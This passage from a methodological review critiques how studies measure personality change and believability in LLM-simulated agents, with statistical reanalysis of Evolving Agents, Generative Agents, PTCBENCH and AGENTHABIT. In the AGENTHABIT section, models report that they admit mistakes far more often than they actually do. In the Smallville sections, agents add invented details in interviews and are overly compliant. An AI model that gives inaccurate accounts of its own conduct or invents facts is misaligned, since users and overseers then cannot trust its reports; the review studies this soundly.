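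Wang and colleagues compared the size of the changes with a human range of d = 0.05 to 0.20, based on a 2024 meta-analysis by Bühler and colleagues. Multiplied by 0.7, this gives 0.035 to 0.14 points. Only 11 to 16 percent of individual responses fell inside the range, while 21 to 40 percent went in the wrong direction, 10 to 32 percent overshot, and 15 to 54 percent fell short. According to the abstract, even changes in the right direction are usually smaller than human ones.

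The numbers don't support that conclusion. A BFI-44 trait score can only move in steps of 0.1 or more, so a change between zero and 0.035 must be zero. The personas that "fell short" didn't change, and the answers of those inside the human range moved by a net total of one point.

The human range also describes the average change in a large group, while the researchers compared it with single personas. Real people would fail this test too. With the BFI-2's eight-week retest reliability (r = 0.76 to 0.84) and a standard deviation of 0.7, the differences between two sets of people's scores would have a standard deviation of

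0.7 × √(2(1 − r)) ≈ 0.40 to 0.48 points

With that much scatter around a small average change, only about one person in ten would fall inside the range, which is slightly worse than the models did. This rough calculation suggests that the comparison should have used averages over all 100 personas.

The same problem affects the finding on spread, but this conclusion probably holds. The changes of the 100 personas had a median standard deviation of 0.19 points. Wang and colleagues compare this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8 and conclude that the models compress individual differences three- to fourfold. But the human range appears to describe how much people differ in their trait levels, not in how much they change. Compared with the 0.40 to 0.48 calculated above, the compression is a little over twofold, and part of the human spread is measurement error. Even so, a divorce seems to affect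 very different personas in much the same way. Gender and world region made almost no difference either. In 93 percent of the combinations, the typical changes of the ten demographic groups had a standard deviation below 0.10 points.

Gemini-3-flash leads the BFI-Adapt ranking with 0.348 out of a possible 1, followed by GLM-4.6 with 0.322 and Qwen3-235B with 0.287. InternLM3-8B-Instruct is last with 0.044. The ranking depends mainly on how orderly a model's personality change is, and Kimi-K2, which matched the direction of human change most often, is only fifth.

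### How much the scores move when nothing happens

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the personality changes were real or just noise. They ran a control that *Evolving Agents* lacked, in which each persona took the questionnaire twice in separate conversations with no event in between. Across eight models, the average absolute change in this control, the noise floor, was 0.025 to 0.080 points. With an event and a reflection, it was 0.100 to 0.237 points, or 1.6 to 9 times the same model's noise floor. The difference was statistically clear for all eight models. Only one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is among the 11 in the main analysis, so the top three models in the ranking have no measured noise floor.

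The noise floor is low because the researchers set the temperature to zero and kept the items in a fixed order, which gives a model few reasons to answer differently. Tosato and colleagues found much larger shifts when they changed the order of the questions. A fixed order is fair for a before-and-after comparison, since it affects both questionnaires equally, but another order might give a different result.

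A more important gap is that the control contained no text between the questionnaires. Frisch and Giulianelli found that writing a story was enough to raise the trait scores of some agents. The shifts after a divorce could therefore come partly from the divorce and partly from having just read and written something in the first person. A control in which agents read a notice about a bus arriving on time, then wrote a reflection of the same length, would separate the two effects. This control is especially necessary because traits moved about as often where no human effect was documented.

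Two other checks supported the results. When the researchers reworded the events, the average change kept its sign in 80 to 93 percent of the 55 combinations, so the results don't depend on one phrasing. They also had the personas answer three unrelated questions, about scheduling, the weather and office supplies, before repeating the questionnaire. Of the changes that had exceeded the noise threshold, 63 to 85 percent were still in the same direction. The delay was short, and the event was presumably still in the conversation, so this is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it had to retrieve the event from memory a week later.

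The fourth check compared the questionnaire with the choices personas made in ten scenarios, two for each trait. Personas picked between concrete actions before and after the event. The correlation between changes in trait scores and changes in choices ranged from 0.003 to 0.105 across the eight models, and was clearly above zero in only three. When both measures changed, they changed in the same direction 48 to 63 percent of the time. Two scenarios per trait make a crude measure, which would weaken any correlation, but Han and colleagues found the same gap between self-report and behaviour. Wang and colleagues list the result among the checks that establish robustness. It shows that the questionnaire scores are repeatable, but gives little reason to think that an agent with a changed score will act differently.

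Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported much larger shifts in *PTCBENCH*. Their benchmark tests models in six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, and after six life events. It uses the NEO-FFI, a Big Five questionnaire with 12 items and a maximum of 60 points per trait. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Dividing by 12 gives shifts of 0.86 and 0.97 on the 1-to-5 scale. Each is more than one human standard deviation, if that is again about 0.7.

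The prompt probably accounts for some of this. It instructs the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and states that the place and event "might subtly influence" its reactions. It also includes the model's earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, along with an instruction to retake the test under the new conditions. An instruction-following model could easily treat this as a request for different answers.

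Yu and colleagues measured reliability by running each assessment three times and calculating the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than from repeating the measurement. For a single run of GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.67 without a situation and 0.64 with one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 0.96 and 0.86. But if the correlation for the averaged runs was 0.8 or lower, the software ran the assessment again. This discarded the noisiest results, so anyone who runs the questionnaire once would see more noise than these figures suggest.

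The benchmark also shows that the software around a model can strongly affect its personality scores. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini both alone and inside AutoGen, a framework for building LLM agents. In several locations, the conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points with AutoGen, compared with about 2 for the model alone. A noise floor measured on a bare model therefore can't be used for the complete agent.

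An agent's starting level also affects how its measured personality changes. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a low level of neuroticism, a divorce raised it by 6.2 points, but with a high level, a divorce lowered it by 2.7. The low setting started at about 13.5, close to the minimum of 12, so the score had little room to fall. Agents with extreme personalities can drift towards the middle for this reason alone, and a log metric would record the drift as development.

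The comparison with human effect sizes is unusable. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, every effect in the detailed life-events table equals the human effect multiplied by a constant for that trait, to within rounding. For Claude, the constant is 1.4 for conscientiousness and 1.5 for extraversion. Independent measurements would not produce this pattern. The table also shows Claude's conscientiousness rising slightly after a divorce, while the text describes a fall of more than 12 points. Gemini's extraversion changes by an implausible d = −18.5 after a divorce, presumably because the calculation divides by the tiny variation between repeated runs of one model instead of by the differences between people.

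### How fast people change, and whether others notice

Average personality change in people is slow. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed American students from their first to their third year of college, with 259 at the start and 150 at the fourth and final assessment. In the students' own ratings, the Big Five trait that changed fastest rose by 0.002 points a month on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 0.04 points over a year and a half, and the change wasn't statistically significant. In *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood*, which measured 1,243 young adults twice, extraversion rose by d = 0.11 and agreeableness barely changed. Oeltjen and Kandler found no substantial average change over four years in 623 people aged 14 to 86 at the start.

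These averages hide a good deal of individual change in both directions. To separate that change from measurement error, Nguyen and colleagues simulated 50,000 students whose personalities never changed, added the error expected from the questionnaire, and recorded how far apart each student's two profiles were by chance. The profiles of about half the real students differed more than those of 99.9 percent of the simulated students. The share who really changed may be lower, because the simulation estimated measurement error from Cronbach's alpha, which can miss variation from one occasion to the next. Researchers could apply the same method to agents, using the scatter from repeated questionnaires as the measurement error.

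The students had also nominated acquaintances, mostly friends and relatives, to rate them. At the start, the students' ratings of themselves agreed well with their acquaintances' ratings. However, the change a student reported did not correlate significantly with the change an acquaintance reported on any trait. Both estimates of change are noisy, which makes agreement harder to detect, but the study offers little evidence that acquaintances notice ordinary personality change over 18 months.

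Oeltjen and Kandler reached a similar result for life events. They had up to three acquaintances rate each participant, and most effects of an event appeared only in the participants' own ratings or only in the acquaintances' ratings. One exception was a fall in extraversion after a significant personal failure, which appeared in both. They ran 126 statistical models with several effects in each, so some of the effects found in only one set of ratings are probably due to chance.

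People can change faster when they try to. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, ran a randomized trial with 1,523 participants, who used a coaching app for three months to change a trait of their choice. Participants who wanted to increase a trait reported a change of d = 0.52, and those who wanted to decrease one reported −0.58. Friends, relatives and partners also reported increases (d = 0.35), but the decreases they reported (d = −0.22) were not significant. The changes lasted at least three months after the coaching ended.

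With a standard deviation of 0.7, the increase observers reported is about a quarter of a point. This is an average over many pairs of people, so a particular friend may not have noticed a change in a particular participant. It is still a useful upper benchmark, because the participants were motivated, worked on one trait for three months, and were rated by people who knew them personally.

### *Evolving Agents* in human units

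The unlabelled scores in *Evolving Agents* are too large for average ratings, which leaves percentages or differences between summed ratings. Both readings are inferences.

If the scores are percentages, one percent equals 0.04 rating points when ratings of 1 to 5 are mapped to 0 to 100 percent, or 0.05 points when the percentage is the rating divided by 5. If the scores are sums, dividing the change by 8.8, the average number of items per trait (44 divided by 5), gives the approximate change per item. Dividing either result by 0.7 converts it to human standard deviations (SD).

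| Agent | Published score | Daily change if percentages | Daily change if sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | 4.37 | 0.17–0.22 points (0.25–0.31 SD) | 0.50 points (0.71 SD) |
| Isabella | 6.52 | 0.26–0.33 points (0.37–0.47 SD) | 0.74 points (1.06 SD) |
| Sophia | 6.77 | 0.27–0.34 points (0.39–0.48 SD) | 0.77 points (1.10 SD) |

Benjamin's and Sophia's scores exactly match what sums would give, and Isabella's would too if her 6.52 were a misprint for 6.53. Percentages would explain all three scores without a misprint, but nothing else in the preprint suggests that the scores are percentages.

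The agents of Wang and colleagues are the closest comparison, because that study also reported average absolute changes across all five traits. Even on the percentage reading, Isabella and Sophia changed more on an ordinary day than the personas in any of the eight models did after a major life event. On the other reading, all three agents changed at least twice as much as those personas.

Comparing these figures with the slow average changes in humans would be unfair, because rises and falls cancel out in those averages, while the *Evolving Agents* metric adds them up. A fairer human figure is the absolute difference between the same person's scores on two questionnaires. From the BFI-2 reliabilities above, this would average about 0.32 to 0.39 points over eight weeks, much of it measurement error. The agents' daily movement is therefore no larger than the ordinary scatter in human answers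 if the scores are percentages, but well beyond it if they are sums.

If Benjamin's six daily changes on the percentage reading were all in the same direction, they would total 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations per trait, about three times the change the coached volunteers reported after three months.

Even someone whose personality changed as fast as the coached volunteers' would shift by only about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly a hundredth of a point, in the three days that the observers in *Evolving Agents* read about. A realistic three-day record of a person therefore contains no personality change that a reader could see, which is relevant to interpreting the observers' decision to rank the real person's record last.

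## Counting changes in what agents do

An agent's questionnaire answers can change even if its daily behavior doesn't. Counting what the agent planned, whom it met and where it went is a more direct check for changes in behavior. Li and colleagues did this in *Evolving Agents* with the daily plans of the agents Benjamin, Isabella and Sophia, again over seven simulated days.

### The distance between two days

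Every item in an agent's plan has one goal from a fixed list, so a day reduces to a row of counts, one for each goal. The distance between day i and day j is the Euclidean distance between their rows:

E(i, j) = √( Σ_k (x_ik − x_jk)² )

Here x_ik is the number of items with goal k on day i. The agent's overall score, which Li and colleagues call its activity level, is the average distance over all pairs of days:

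A = Σ_{i<j} E(i, j) / ( n(n − 1) / 2 )

Seven days make 21 pairs. These invented days show how the distance behaves:

| Day | Learning | Social | Exercise | Relaxation | Distance from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One learning session becomes social | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| One learning session becomes social, one relaxation session becomes exercise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
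| Two learning sessions become social | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| One extra exercise session | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping one activity for another changes two counts by one each, which gives a distance of √2, or 1.41. Two swaps between different pairs of goals give √4, or 2, but two swaps between the same pair give √8, or 2.83, because squaring gives more weight to large changes in a few categories.

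The full system scored higher than the ablated version for all three agents:

| Agent | Full system | Ablated version | Gain | Ablated score as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella | 2.293 | 1.416 | 0.877 | 62% |
| Benjamin | 2.152 | 1.742 | 0.410 | 81% |
| Sophia | 1.949 | 1.474 | 0.475 | 76% |

If every swap involves a different pair of goals, m swaps give a distance of √(2m), so the distance gives an approximate number of swaps. Isabella's number rises from about 1.0 to 2.6, Benjamin's from 1.5 to 2.3 and Sophia's from 1.1 to 1.9. On average, about one more activity changes between one day and another. If the swaps keep involving the same two goals, the increase is only about a third to two thirds of an activity.

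The effect is small, but this comparison is fairer than the one with the questionnaire because the ablated agent's planner generates a new schedule every morning, which can differ from the previous day's even when the agent's description is the same.

### How much of the variation is noise

The ablated score is a rough noise floor for the effect of rewriting an agent's personality. Most of the variation in the plans, between 62 and 81 percent, remained when the description stayed the same all week. Some of this must be randomness in the model's output, and some is a reasonable response to events, since the ablated agents still had memories and invitations from friends. To measure the randomness alone, researchers could have the model plan the same morning many times, with the same memories and description, and compute the distances between those plans.

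Li and colleagues say that the two versions' planners differed only in whether they received the updated personality. That would make the ablated version a good control for the nightly rewriting. But it may also have lacked the feelings component, which can change plans by itself. In one of their examples, a conversation with Sophia turns Isabella's excitement into fear, so she drops her plan and goes to a square to calm down. If the counts include revised plans like this one, removing the feelings component would make an agent's days more alike even if its personality had no effect.

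They also report no repeat runs, so nobody knows how much the score would vary from one simulated week to the next. If chance alone decided each result independently, the full system would still score higher for all three agents one time in eight. The three results aren't fully independent, though, because these agents meet and invite one another.

A simple invented planner gives an idea of how large the chance variation could be. Its days are identical except for three slots. A coin toss decides each slot between two goals, and no two slots share a goal. The planner's rule never changes, but its average distance is 1.59, which is within the range of the ablated scores. Its score for a seven-day week has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of 0.21. Compared with that, Isabella's gain of 0.88 is hard to attribute to chance, while Benjamin's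 0.41 is borderline. If one coin toss decides all three slots together, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 0.38, and Benjamin's gain could easily be chance. Running each version five or ten times would have measured the chance variation directly.

### Variety, development and believability

Like the questionnaire metric, the score doesn't distinguish lasting change from fluctuation, which weakens it as evidence of evolution. It averages over every pair of days regardless of their order, so shuffling Isabella's week would leave it unchanged. An agent scores 0.81 whether it swaps one study session for a social one on Thursday and keeps to the new routine, or alternates between the two routines all week.

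The individual distances can separate these cases. If an agent's behaviour is developing, days that are far apart should differ more than neighbouring days, while random variation should produce similar distances however far apart the days are. The goal counts can also show the direction of change. Benjamin is supposed to be overcoming his introversion, so his plans should contain more social items at the end of the week than at the beginning. A rise in his social count would be much better evidence for the third hypothesis, that personality evolution changes behaviour, than a rise in his overall variety.

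The categories are also coarse, leaving out whom an agent meets, what the two discuss, and when and where it happens. In one of the preprint's examples, Isabella has plans with Benjamin but accepts a competing invitation from Sophia because she expects that conversation to matter more for her development. This choice could reveal a changed personality, but it doesn't change the social count. Benjamin's decision to read literature in the library instead of working on computer science would probably not change the counts either, since both activities count as learning.

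The metric could also count a change where there was none, because the model assigns the goals while it plans. It might label a walk in the park as relaxation on Monday and as exercise on Tuesday, which would add 1.41 to the distance between two identical walks. *Evolving Agents* reports no check of how consistently the model used the labels.

Even with perfect categories, a higher score would not mean more believable behavior. A planner that picked eight activities a day at random from six goals would score about 3.5, far above any of the agents, but its days would make no sense. Students and office workers also repeat much of their week. The researchers had a real person's record for the human evaluation. Coding it into the same goals would have given at least a first idea of whether a believable score is nearer 1.5 or 2.2.

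### News, acquaintances and a party

In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues ran a whole town of 25 agents for two simulated days and measured how news spread, how many agents got to know each other and how many came to a party. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez, the café owner, knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party.

| Measure | Start | End |
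|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew about the party | 1 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Agents who knew about Sam's candidacy | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Network density | 0.167 | 0.74 |
| Invited agents who came to the party | – | 5 of 12 |

Only part of this comes directly from the log. To measure the spread of news, the researchers interviewed every agent at the end, asking whether it knew about the party and who was running for mayor, and marked each answer as a yes or a no. For every yes, they searched the agent's memory stream for the conversation where it had heard the news. They found one every time, so no agent had made up its knowledge.

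This check catches agents that falsely claim to know the news, but it misses agents that have the news in memory and answer no because the software fails to retrieve the right entry. Such failures occurred in the separate interviews used for the believability ranking. Rajiv, a painter, said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom wasn't sure there was a party but remembered what he planned to discuss at it. The counts of 13 and 8 therefore include only agents who could report the news, and more may have heard it. Searching all 25 memory streams would show how many had heard it, and the difference would measure how often retrieval failed.

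Network density is the share of possible pairs who know each other:

η = 2|E| / ( |V|(|V| − 1) )

|V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of pairs in which both agents say they know of the other. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so the density rose from 50 pairs to 222. The researchers again checked the answers against the memory streams and found that 6 of 453, or 1.3 percent, were hallucinated. The 453 are probably the positive answers at the end, since 222 mutual pairs already require 444.

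Over two days, the average agent went from about 4 mutual acquaintances to about 18, in a town with 24 other agents. The increase is evidence, as Park and colleagues argue, that relationships form without a script. But few people get to know 14 neighbours in two days, and knowing of someone is a weak test of a relationship. The researchers also noticed that the agents were excessively polite and cooperative, probably because of how the underlying model was trained. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even ones that didn't suit her, such as a networking event. If agents greet everyone and never refuse a conversation, their network will become dense because of behaviour that makes them less believable.

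Attendance is the cleanest of these measures because it depends on what agents did. Of the 12 agents who heard about the party, 5 went to the café at the right time. When the researchers interviewed the 7 who stayed away, three cited conflicting commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming show. The other four said they were interested, which would have counted in their favour if they had been judged by interview alone, but the log shows that they never planned to go.

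The group results come from a single run with no ablation. Park and colleagues tested ablated versions only on interview questions, and every version answered from memories that the full system had collected. The experiment therefore can't show whether the party needed reflection or would have happened with agents that had only a memory and a daily plan. Doing only one run was understandable, since it took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The run shows that agents can coordinate in this way, but more runs would be needed to estimate how often they do.

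### Behavioural traits from thousands of records

Two projects from September 2026 check reliability more carefully. Both look for stable habits in records of models working as assistants rather than as simulated characters, but their tests would be just as useful for simulations.

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied everyday requests that an assistant can reasonably handle in several ways, such as limiting a child's tablet use or planning a move. Three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading 408 records from eight models and noting how the models differed. Three language models also read the records and listed differences. Together they proposed 716 differences, which the team merged into 23 "axes", each with a definition, a set of labels and a rule for choosing between them.

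Some axes need little more than counting. One records whether the agent ran zero, one to three, four to eight, or nine or more web searches. Another records whether it asked the user questions before its first real answer, afterwards, both or never. Other axes require judgement, such as whether an agent that revises its work after criticism admits a mistake or just makes the change. For the main benchmark, 18 models did 86 tasks three times each, with another model playing the user. A language model then labelled all 4,644 records. A model's profile is how often it received each label on each axis.

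The researchers first checked the labels. Three people labelled the same 17 records, and pairs of them agreed 63 percent of the time on average. The language model chosen as labeller agreed with each person between 65 and 82 percent of the time. It matched the majority label in 83.5 percent of the cases that had one, but this doesn't show that the model is more accurate than people, because a majority vote filters out individual errors and excludes the cases where all three people disagreed.

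Behaviour also varied between runs. On a separate set of 17 tasks, two runs of the same task received the same label 64 percent of the time when they used the same model and 53 percent of the time when they used different models. A single record is therefore only weak evidence of a model's habits.

Averaging over many records helps a lot. The researchers built a profile of one model from some of the tasks and tried to match it to profiles of all 18 models built from the remaining tasks. Random guessing would pick the right model about 6 percent of the time.

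| Tasks in the first profile | Matched to the right model | Average distance between two profiles of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.39 |
| 9 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 43 | 90% | 0.09 |

The distance runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. Complete profiles of two different models are about 0.20 apart on average. So with data from only one task, a model can appear further from itself than it typically is from another model. Comparing a simulated character's Monday with its Tuesday involves about as little data, so a difference between them is hard to interpret until someone has measured how far apart two ordinary days usually are.

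The project also found the gap between self-report and behaviour on much more concrete questions. When Song, Yang and colleagues asked 14 models to choose their typical behaviour on each axis, the answer matched their most common observed behaviour 51 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. The models' answers matched the other models' behaviour nearly as often, at 49 percent. In 96 percent of their answers, the models said they openly admit mistakes when they revise their work, but they did so in 23 percent of the cases where the question applied.

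Another experiment is directly relevant to systems that change an agent by rewriting its description. The researchers instructed two Gemma 4 models to adopt the behaviour they showed least often on each axis. In the larger model, these behaviours rose from 3.6 percent of cases to 23.0 percent on average, but the effect varied widely by behaviour. An instruction to use decorative symbols throughout raised their use from 16.5 to 98.4 percent, while an instruction to cite sources systematically raised that behaviour only from 4.1 to 6.6 percent. Rewriting an agent's personality may likewise change its style immediately but its habits hardly at all, so a log metric can show a large change or none depending on what it counts.

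Zhao and colleagues, whose six behavioural traits barely correlated with self-reported personality, started from a much wider set of measurements. They sampled 27,803 records from their collection. A language model labelled short passages in each step as planning, reasoning, executing and so on. The researchers turned these labels into 211 features, including how often each kind of behaviour occurred, which kinds appeared together, which followed which, and whether they came early or late. Another 107 features described the agents' language, mostly as the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns or positive emotion.

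They first adjusted the features for the task and for the software around the model, since either can make a model look more talkative or more careful than it is. A feature then had to pass three tests:

- **Stability within a task.** The researchers split a model's records on one task into random halves and correlated the halves' averages across models and tasks. They corrected the correlation r for the smaller samples with the formula 2r/(1 + r), and the result had to be at least 0.70.
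- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that scored high on one task had to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.30.
- **Differences between models.** At least 10 percent of the remaining variation had to lie between models instead of between records of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those also passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Many plausible measures of agent behaviour thus reflected only noise or habits specific to one kind of task. No one has tested the goal counts in *Evolving Agents* in this way.

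Factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six traits. A "planful" model states its next step almost every time, and a "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before acting. The other four traits describe writing style. "Energetic" models, for example, write phrases like "let me check" and use positive interjections. The researchers repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time, and the planful and deliberate traits barely changed in any of the repeats. The weakest trait, "absolutist", which reflects words such as "never" and "always", changed considerably when they left out software engineering.

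These traits are stable, but there is only weak evidence that two of them, planful and deliberate, measure what their names describe. Both depend mainly on the language model's labels for planning and reasoning. To check the labels, a person annotated 56 steps from eight records. Agreement between the person and the model, measured by kappa, was only 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model labelled 22 of the steps as planning, and the person labelled 11. The model may label planning consistently but by a different standard from a person's, which would produce high reliability without showing that people would recognise the behaviour as planning. The sample is small, so the real agreement could be higher or lower.

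Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, compared six systems on software engineering and found that consistency across repeats of one task is a separate property from consistency across different tasks. In a simulation, an agent could plan the same Tuesday almost identically every time and still react to a party and an exam like two different people. Repeating one morning would therefore show how random the planner is, but showing whether the agent has a recognisable character would require a variety of situations.

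Benjamin, Isabella and Sophia all ran on versions of GPT-4, so methods that profile models would mostly detect what the three have in common. To find what distinguishes Benjamin, researchers would have to test characters rather than models. They could randomly split a few weeks of his days into two halves and look for features that are more similar between the halves than between either half and Sophia's days. They could then use those features to check whether his later weeks differ from his earlier ones by more than the random halves differ from each other.

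## Asking people to rate and rank agents

Counting goals and conversations can show that an agent's days differ, but not whether observers would find them lifelike. To learn that, researchers have to ask people, who usually either rate each agent on a fixed scale or rank several versions of an agent in order. Rankings avoid the problem that one person may give a 4 where another would give a 3 for the same behavior, but they can't show whether the versions were good or bad overall, because one version ranks first even if all of them are bad.

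### Interviews in Smallville

Park and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, for sessions of about 30 minutes. Each person watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent's life in the town and could look up anything in its memory stream. The person then read how five versions of that agent had answered the same interview questions and ranked the versions from most to least believable.

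The interview had five questions in each of five areas: the agent's knowledge of itself, its memory, its plans, its reactions to surprises and its reflections. Each rater saw one random question from each area. Some questions had a right answer, such as who was running for mayor, while others needed only common sense, such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning.

The full version could draw on the whole memory stream. One ablated version had no access to reflections, another had no access to reflections or plans, and the most limited had no access to the memory stream. The fifth set of answers came from people who had watched the replay and answered in character.

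Some differences were easy to spot. When the interviewer asked Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday, the Maria without reflections said she didn't know what he liked, despite their many conversations. The Maria with the full architecture suggested books or software for composing music, because he was interested in mathematical composition.

An interview shows how well an agent talks about its life, but an agent that talks well may not behave believably. Four agents, for example, said they were interested in Isabella's party but never planned to go. The format also favours versions with more memory. Without her memories, Abigail denied knowing Rajiv, an acquaintance, and an evaluator who could read her memory stream could see that this was false. The ranking therefore mixes believability with factual recall, and separate results for each of the five areas would show how much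 each contributes.

Invented details can make an agent more convincing to evaluators who don't check its memory stream. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. An evaluator who checks the memory stream may mark this down.

### Three days of text logs

In a pilot, Li and colleagues first showed two people the simulation itself, as an animation of ten days of one agent's life. The researchers reported that the images distracted the two from the agent's personality, that ten days of text was too much to take in, and that watching took too long. Two people can't prove much, but their trouble is relevant to the claim that the agents change in ways observers can perceive, because they found the agent's development hard to follow even though they were there to evaluate it.

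For the main study, the researchers replaced the animation with text and cut the ten days to three. They recruited 30 people aged 18 to 34, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each observer spent about an hour reading and taking notes while telling the experimenters what they were thinking. They read about three agents, plus the four groups they ranked: the full system, two ablated versions and a real person's record. If none overlapped, that makes 21 daily records, at just under three minutes each.

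The experimenters had told the observers to give little weight to the time factor and to concentrate on whether the process of evolution was believable. Afterwards, the observers filled in a questionnaire with the logs still at hand. Two questions asked for a score from 0 to 5:

- How similar are the differences in personality and behaviour among the agents to those between real people?
- How similar is the agents' growth in personality and behaviour to that of real people?

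Finally, the observers ranked the four groups by how human-like this growth was and explained their order in words.

Real people hardly change in three days, so an observer might reasonably reject any visible growth as far too fast. Under the instruction about time, observers had to set this objection aside, so the study tested whether the agents' development made a plausible story, not whether it could plausibly happen in three days. Observers also knew from the instruction, before they began, that there was an evolution to judge.

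### From rankings to TrueSkill scores

Both studies used TrueSkill to turn their rankings into scores. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel designed the system to match players in online games (*TrueSkill*). The studies treated each version of an agent as a player and each observer's ranking as one game.

Every player has an estimated skill μ, which usually starts at 25, and an uncertainty σ, which usually starts at 25/3 (8.33). The model assumes that a player's performance in a game varies randomly around their skill with a standard deviation β, usually 25/6 (4.17), and that the order of the performances decides the ranking. When observers rank agents, this variation represents differences in the observers' taste and attention. After each game, the program raises μ for players who did better than expected, lowers it for players who did worse, and usually reduces σ. The next game starts from these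 new values.

In an example from the documentation of the Python package TrueSkill, two new players start with scores of 25, and one beats the other. The winner's score rises to 29.40, the loser's falls to 20.60, and both uncertainties fall from 8.33 to 7.17.

The difference between two scores can be converted into the chance that a further observer would rank one version above the other:

P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

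Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. In *Evolving Agents*, the full system scored 29.89 with an uncertainty of 1.61, and Group 2, the ablated version, scored 23.18 with an uncertainty of 1.13. With the default β, the calculation is 6.71 / √(34.72 + 2.59 + 1.28) = 1.08, which gives a probability of 86 percent. The table shows the same conversion for every agent condition.

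| Study and condition | μ | σ | Chance that the full version ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents*, full | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| No memory stream | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |
| *Evolving Agents*, full (Group 1) | 29.89 | 1.61 | – |
| Group 2 | 23.18 | 1.13 | 86% |
| Group 3 | 22.95 | 1.15 | 87% |

These percentages assume that both teams used the default settings. The average score across all conditions, including the human ones, was 25.3 in the first study and 24.3 in the second. Both are close to the default starting value of 25, but this doesn't confirm the value of β.

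TrueSkill scores also depend on which versions are being compared, so a score of 29.89 in one study doesn't mean the same as 29.89 in the other. Adding a very weak version to either study would raise the other versions' scores without making them more believable.

Two mean scores in *Evolving Agents* match means in *Generative Agents* to the second decimal, though the uncertainties differ. The full system scores 29.89 in both studies. The other shared mean, 22.95, is the score of Group 3 in *Evolving Agents* and of the human-written answers in *Generative Agents*. Both values are still in the last revision of the *Evolving Agents* preprint. Anyone with that study's 30 original rankings could recompute its scores.

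Only the comparison between Groups 2 and 3 in *Evolving Agents* isolates a single part, the detailed character description. Based on the scores, Group 2 had a 51 or 52 percent chance of ranking higher than Group 3, and the researchers found no significant difference. This contradicts the preprint's statement that each component is critical to strong performance. The detailed description might still matter when the system rewrites it every night, but the study had no version that could test this.

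### Ratings above 3

Li and colleagues analysed the ratings from 0 to 5 with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using 3 as the neutral value. The test subtracts 3 from every rating, drops the zeros and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and the smaller sum is T. If the observers had no overall tendency to rate above or below 3, the two sums would be similar, so a small T means that the ratings were mostly on one side of 3.

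T was 11.0 for the question about differences between agents and 11.5 for the question about growth (p < 0.001 for both). Any five observers' ranks add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, so at most four of the 30 observers can have given a score below 3 on either question. Few observers therefore found the agents clearly unlike people. The test is less informative about how high the ratings were. It drops scores of exactly 3, so p could still have been below 0.001 if ten observers had given that score.

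The researchers treated 3 as the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 5, but the midpoint is 2.5. This mistake made their test stricter, because 3 is harder to beat. A bigger problem is that the observers didn't answer these two questions about the ablated versions, so we can't tell whether agents with fixed personalities would also have scored above 3.

In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used scales from 0 to 5. Their baseline agents, which worked much like those of Park and colleagues, averaged 4.21 for credible behaviour. The raters, tasks and wording were different, but the result suggests that 3 is a low standard for current agents.

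The questions also don't measure perceivable change. Both ask how human-like something is and assume that it exists. An observer who noticed no growth had no clear way to say so, and might have given a low score because an agent that never changes isn't human-like, or a high score because real people don't change in three days either. *Evolving Agents* nevertheless takes the ratings to show that participants found the growth "obvious and reasonable". The high scores give some support to "reasonable", but no question asked whether the growth was obvious.

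The question about growth is used to test two hypotheses, that the agents' personalities evolve and that this evolution changes their behaviour. It covers personality and behaviour together, so an observer could give a 4 after seeing Benjamin's description become more sociable while his schedule stayed the same. Even clear growth in both wouldn't show that one caused the other.

The preprint also counts the ranking as support for all three hypotheses, including the one about differences between agents. But the observers ranked versions by the growth of one agent, so the ranking doesn't show whether Isabella, Benjamin and Sophia seem like different people.

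### Reading the agent's own account

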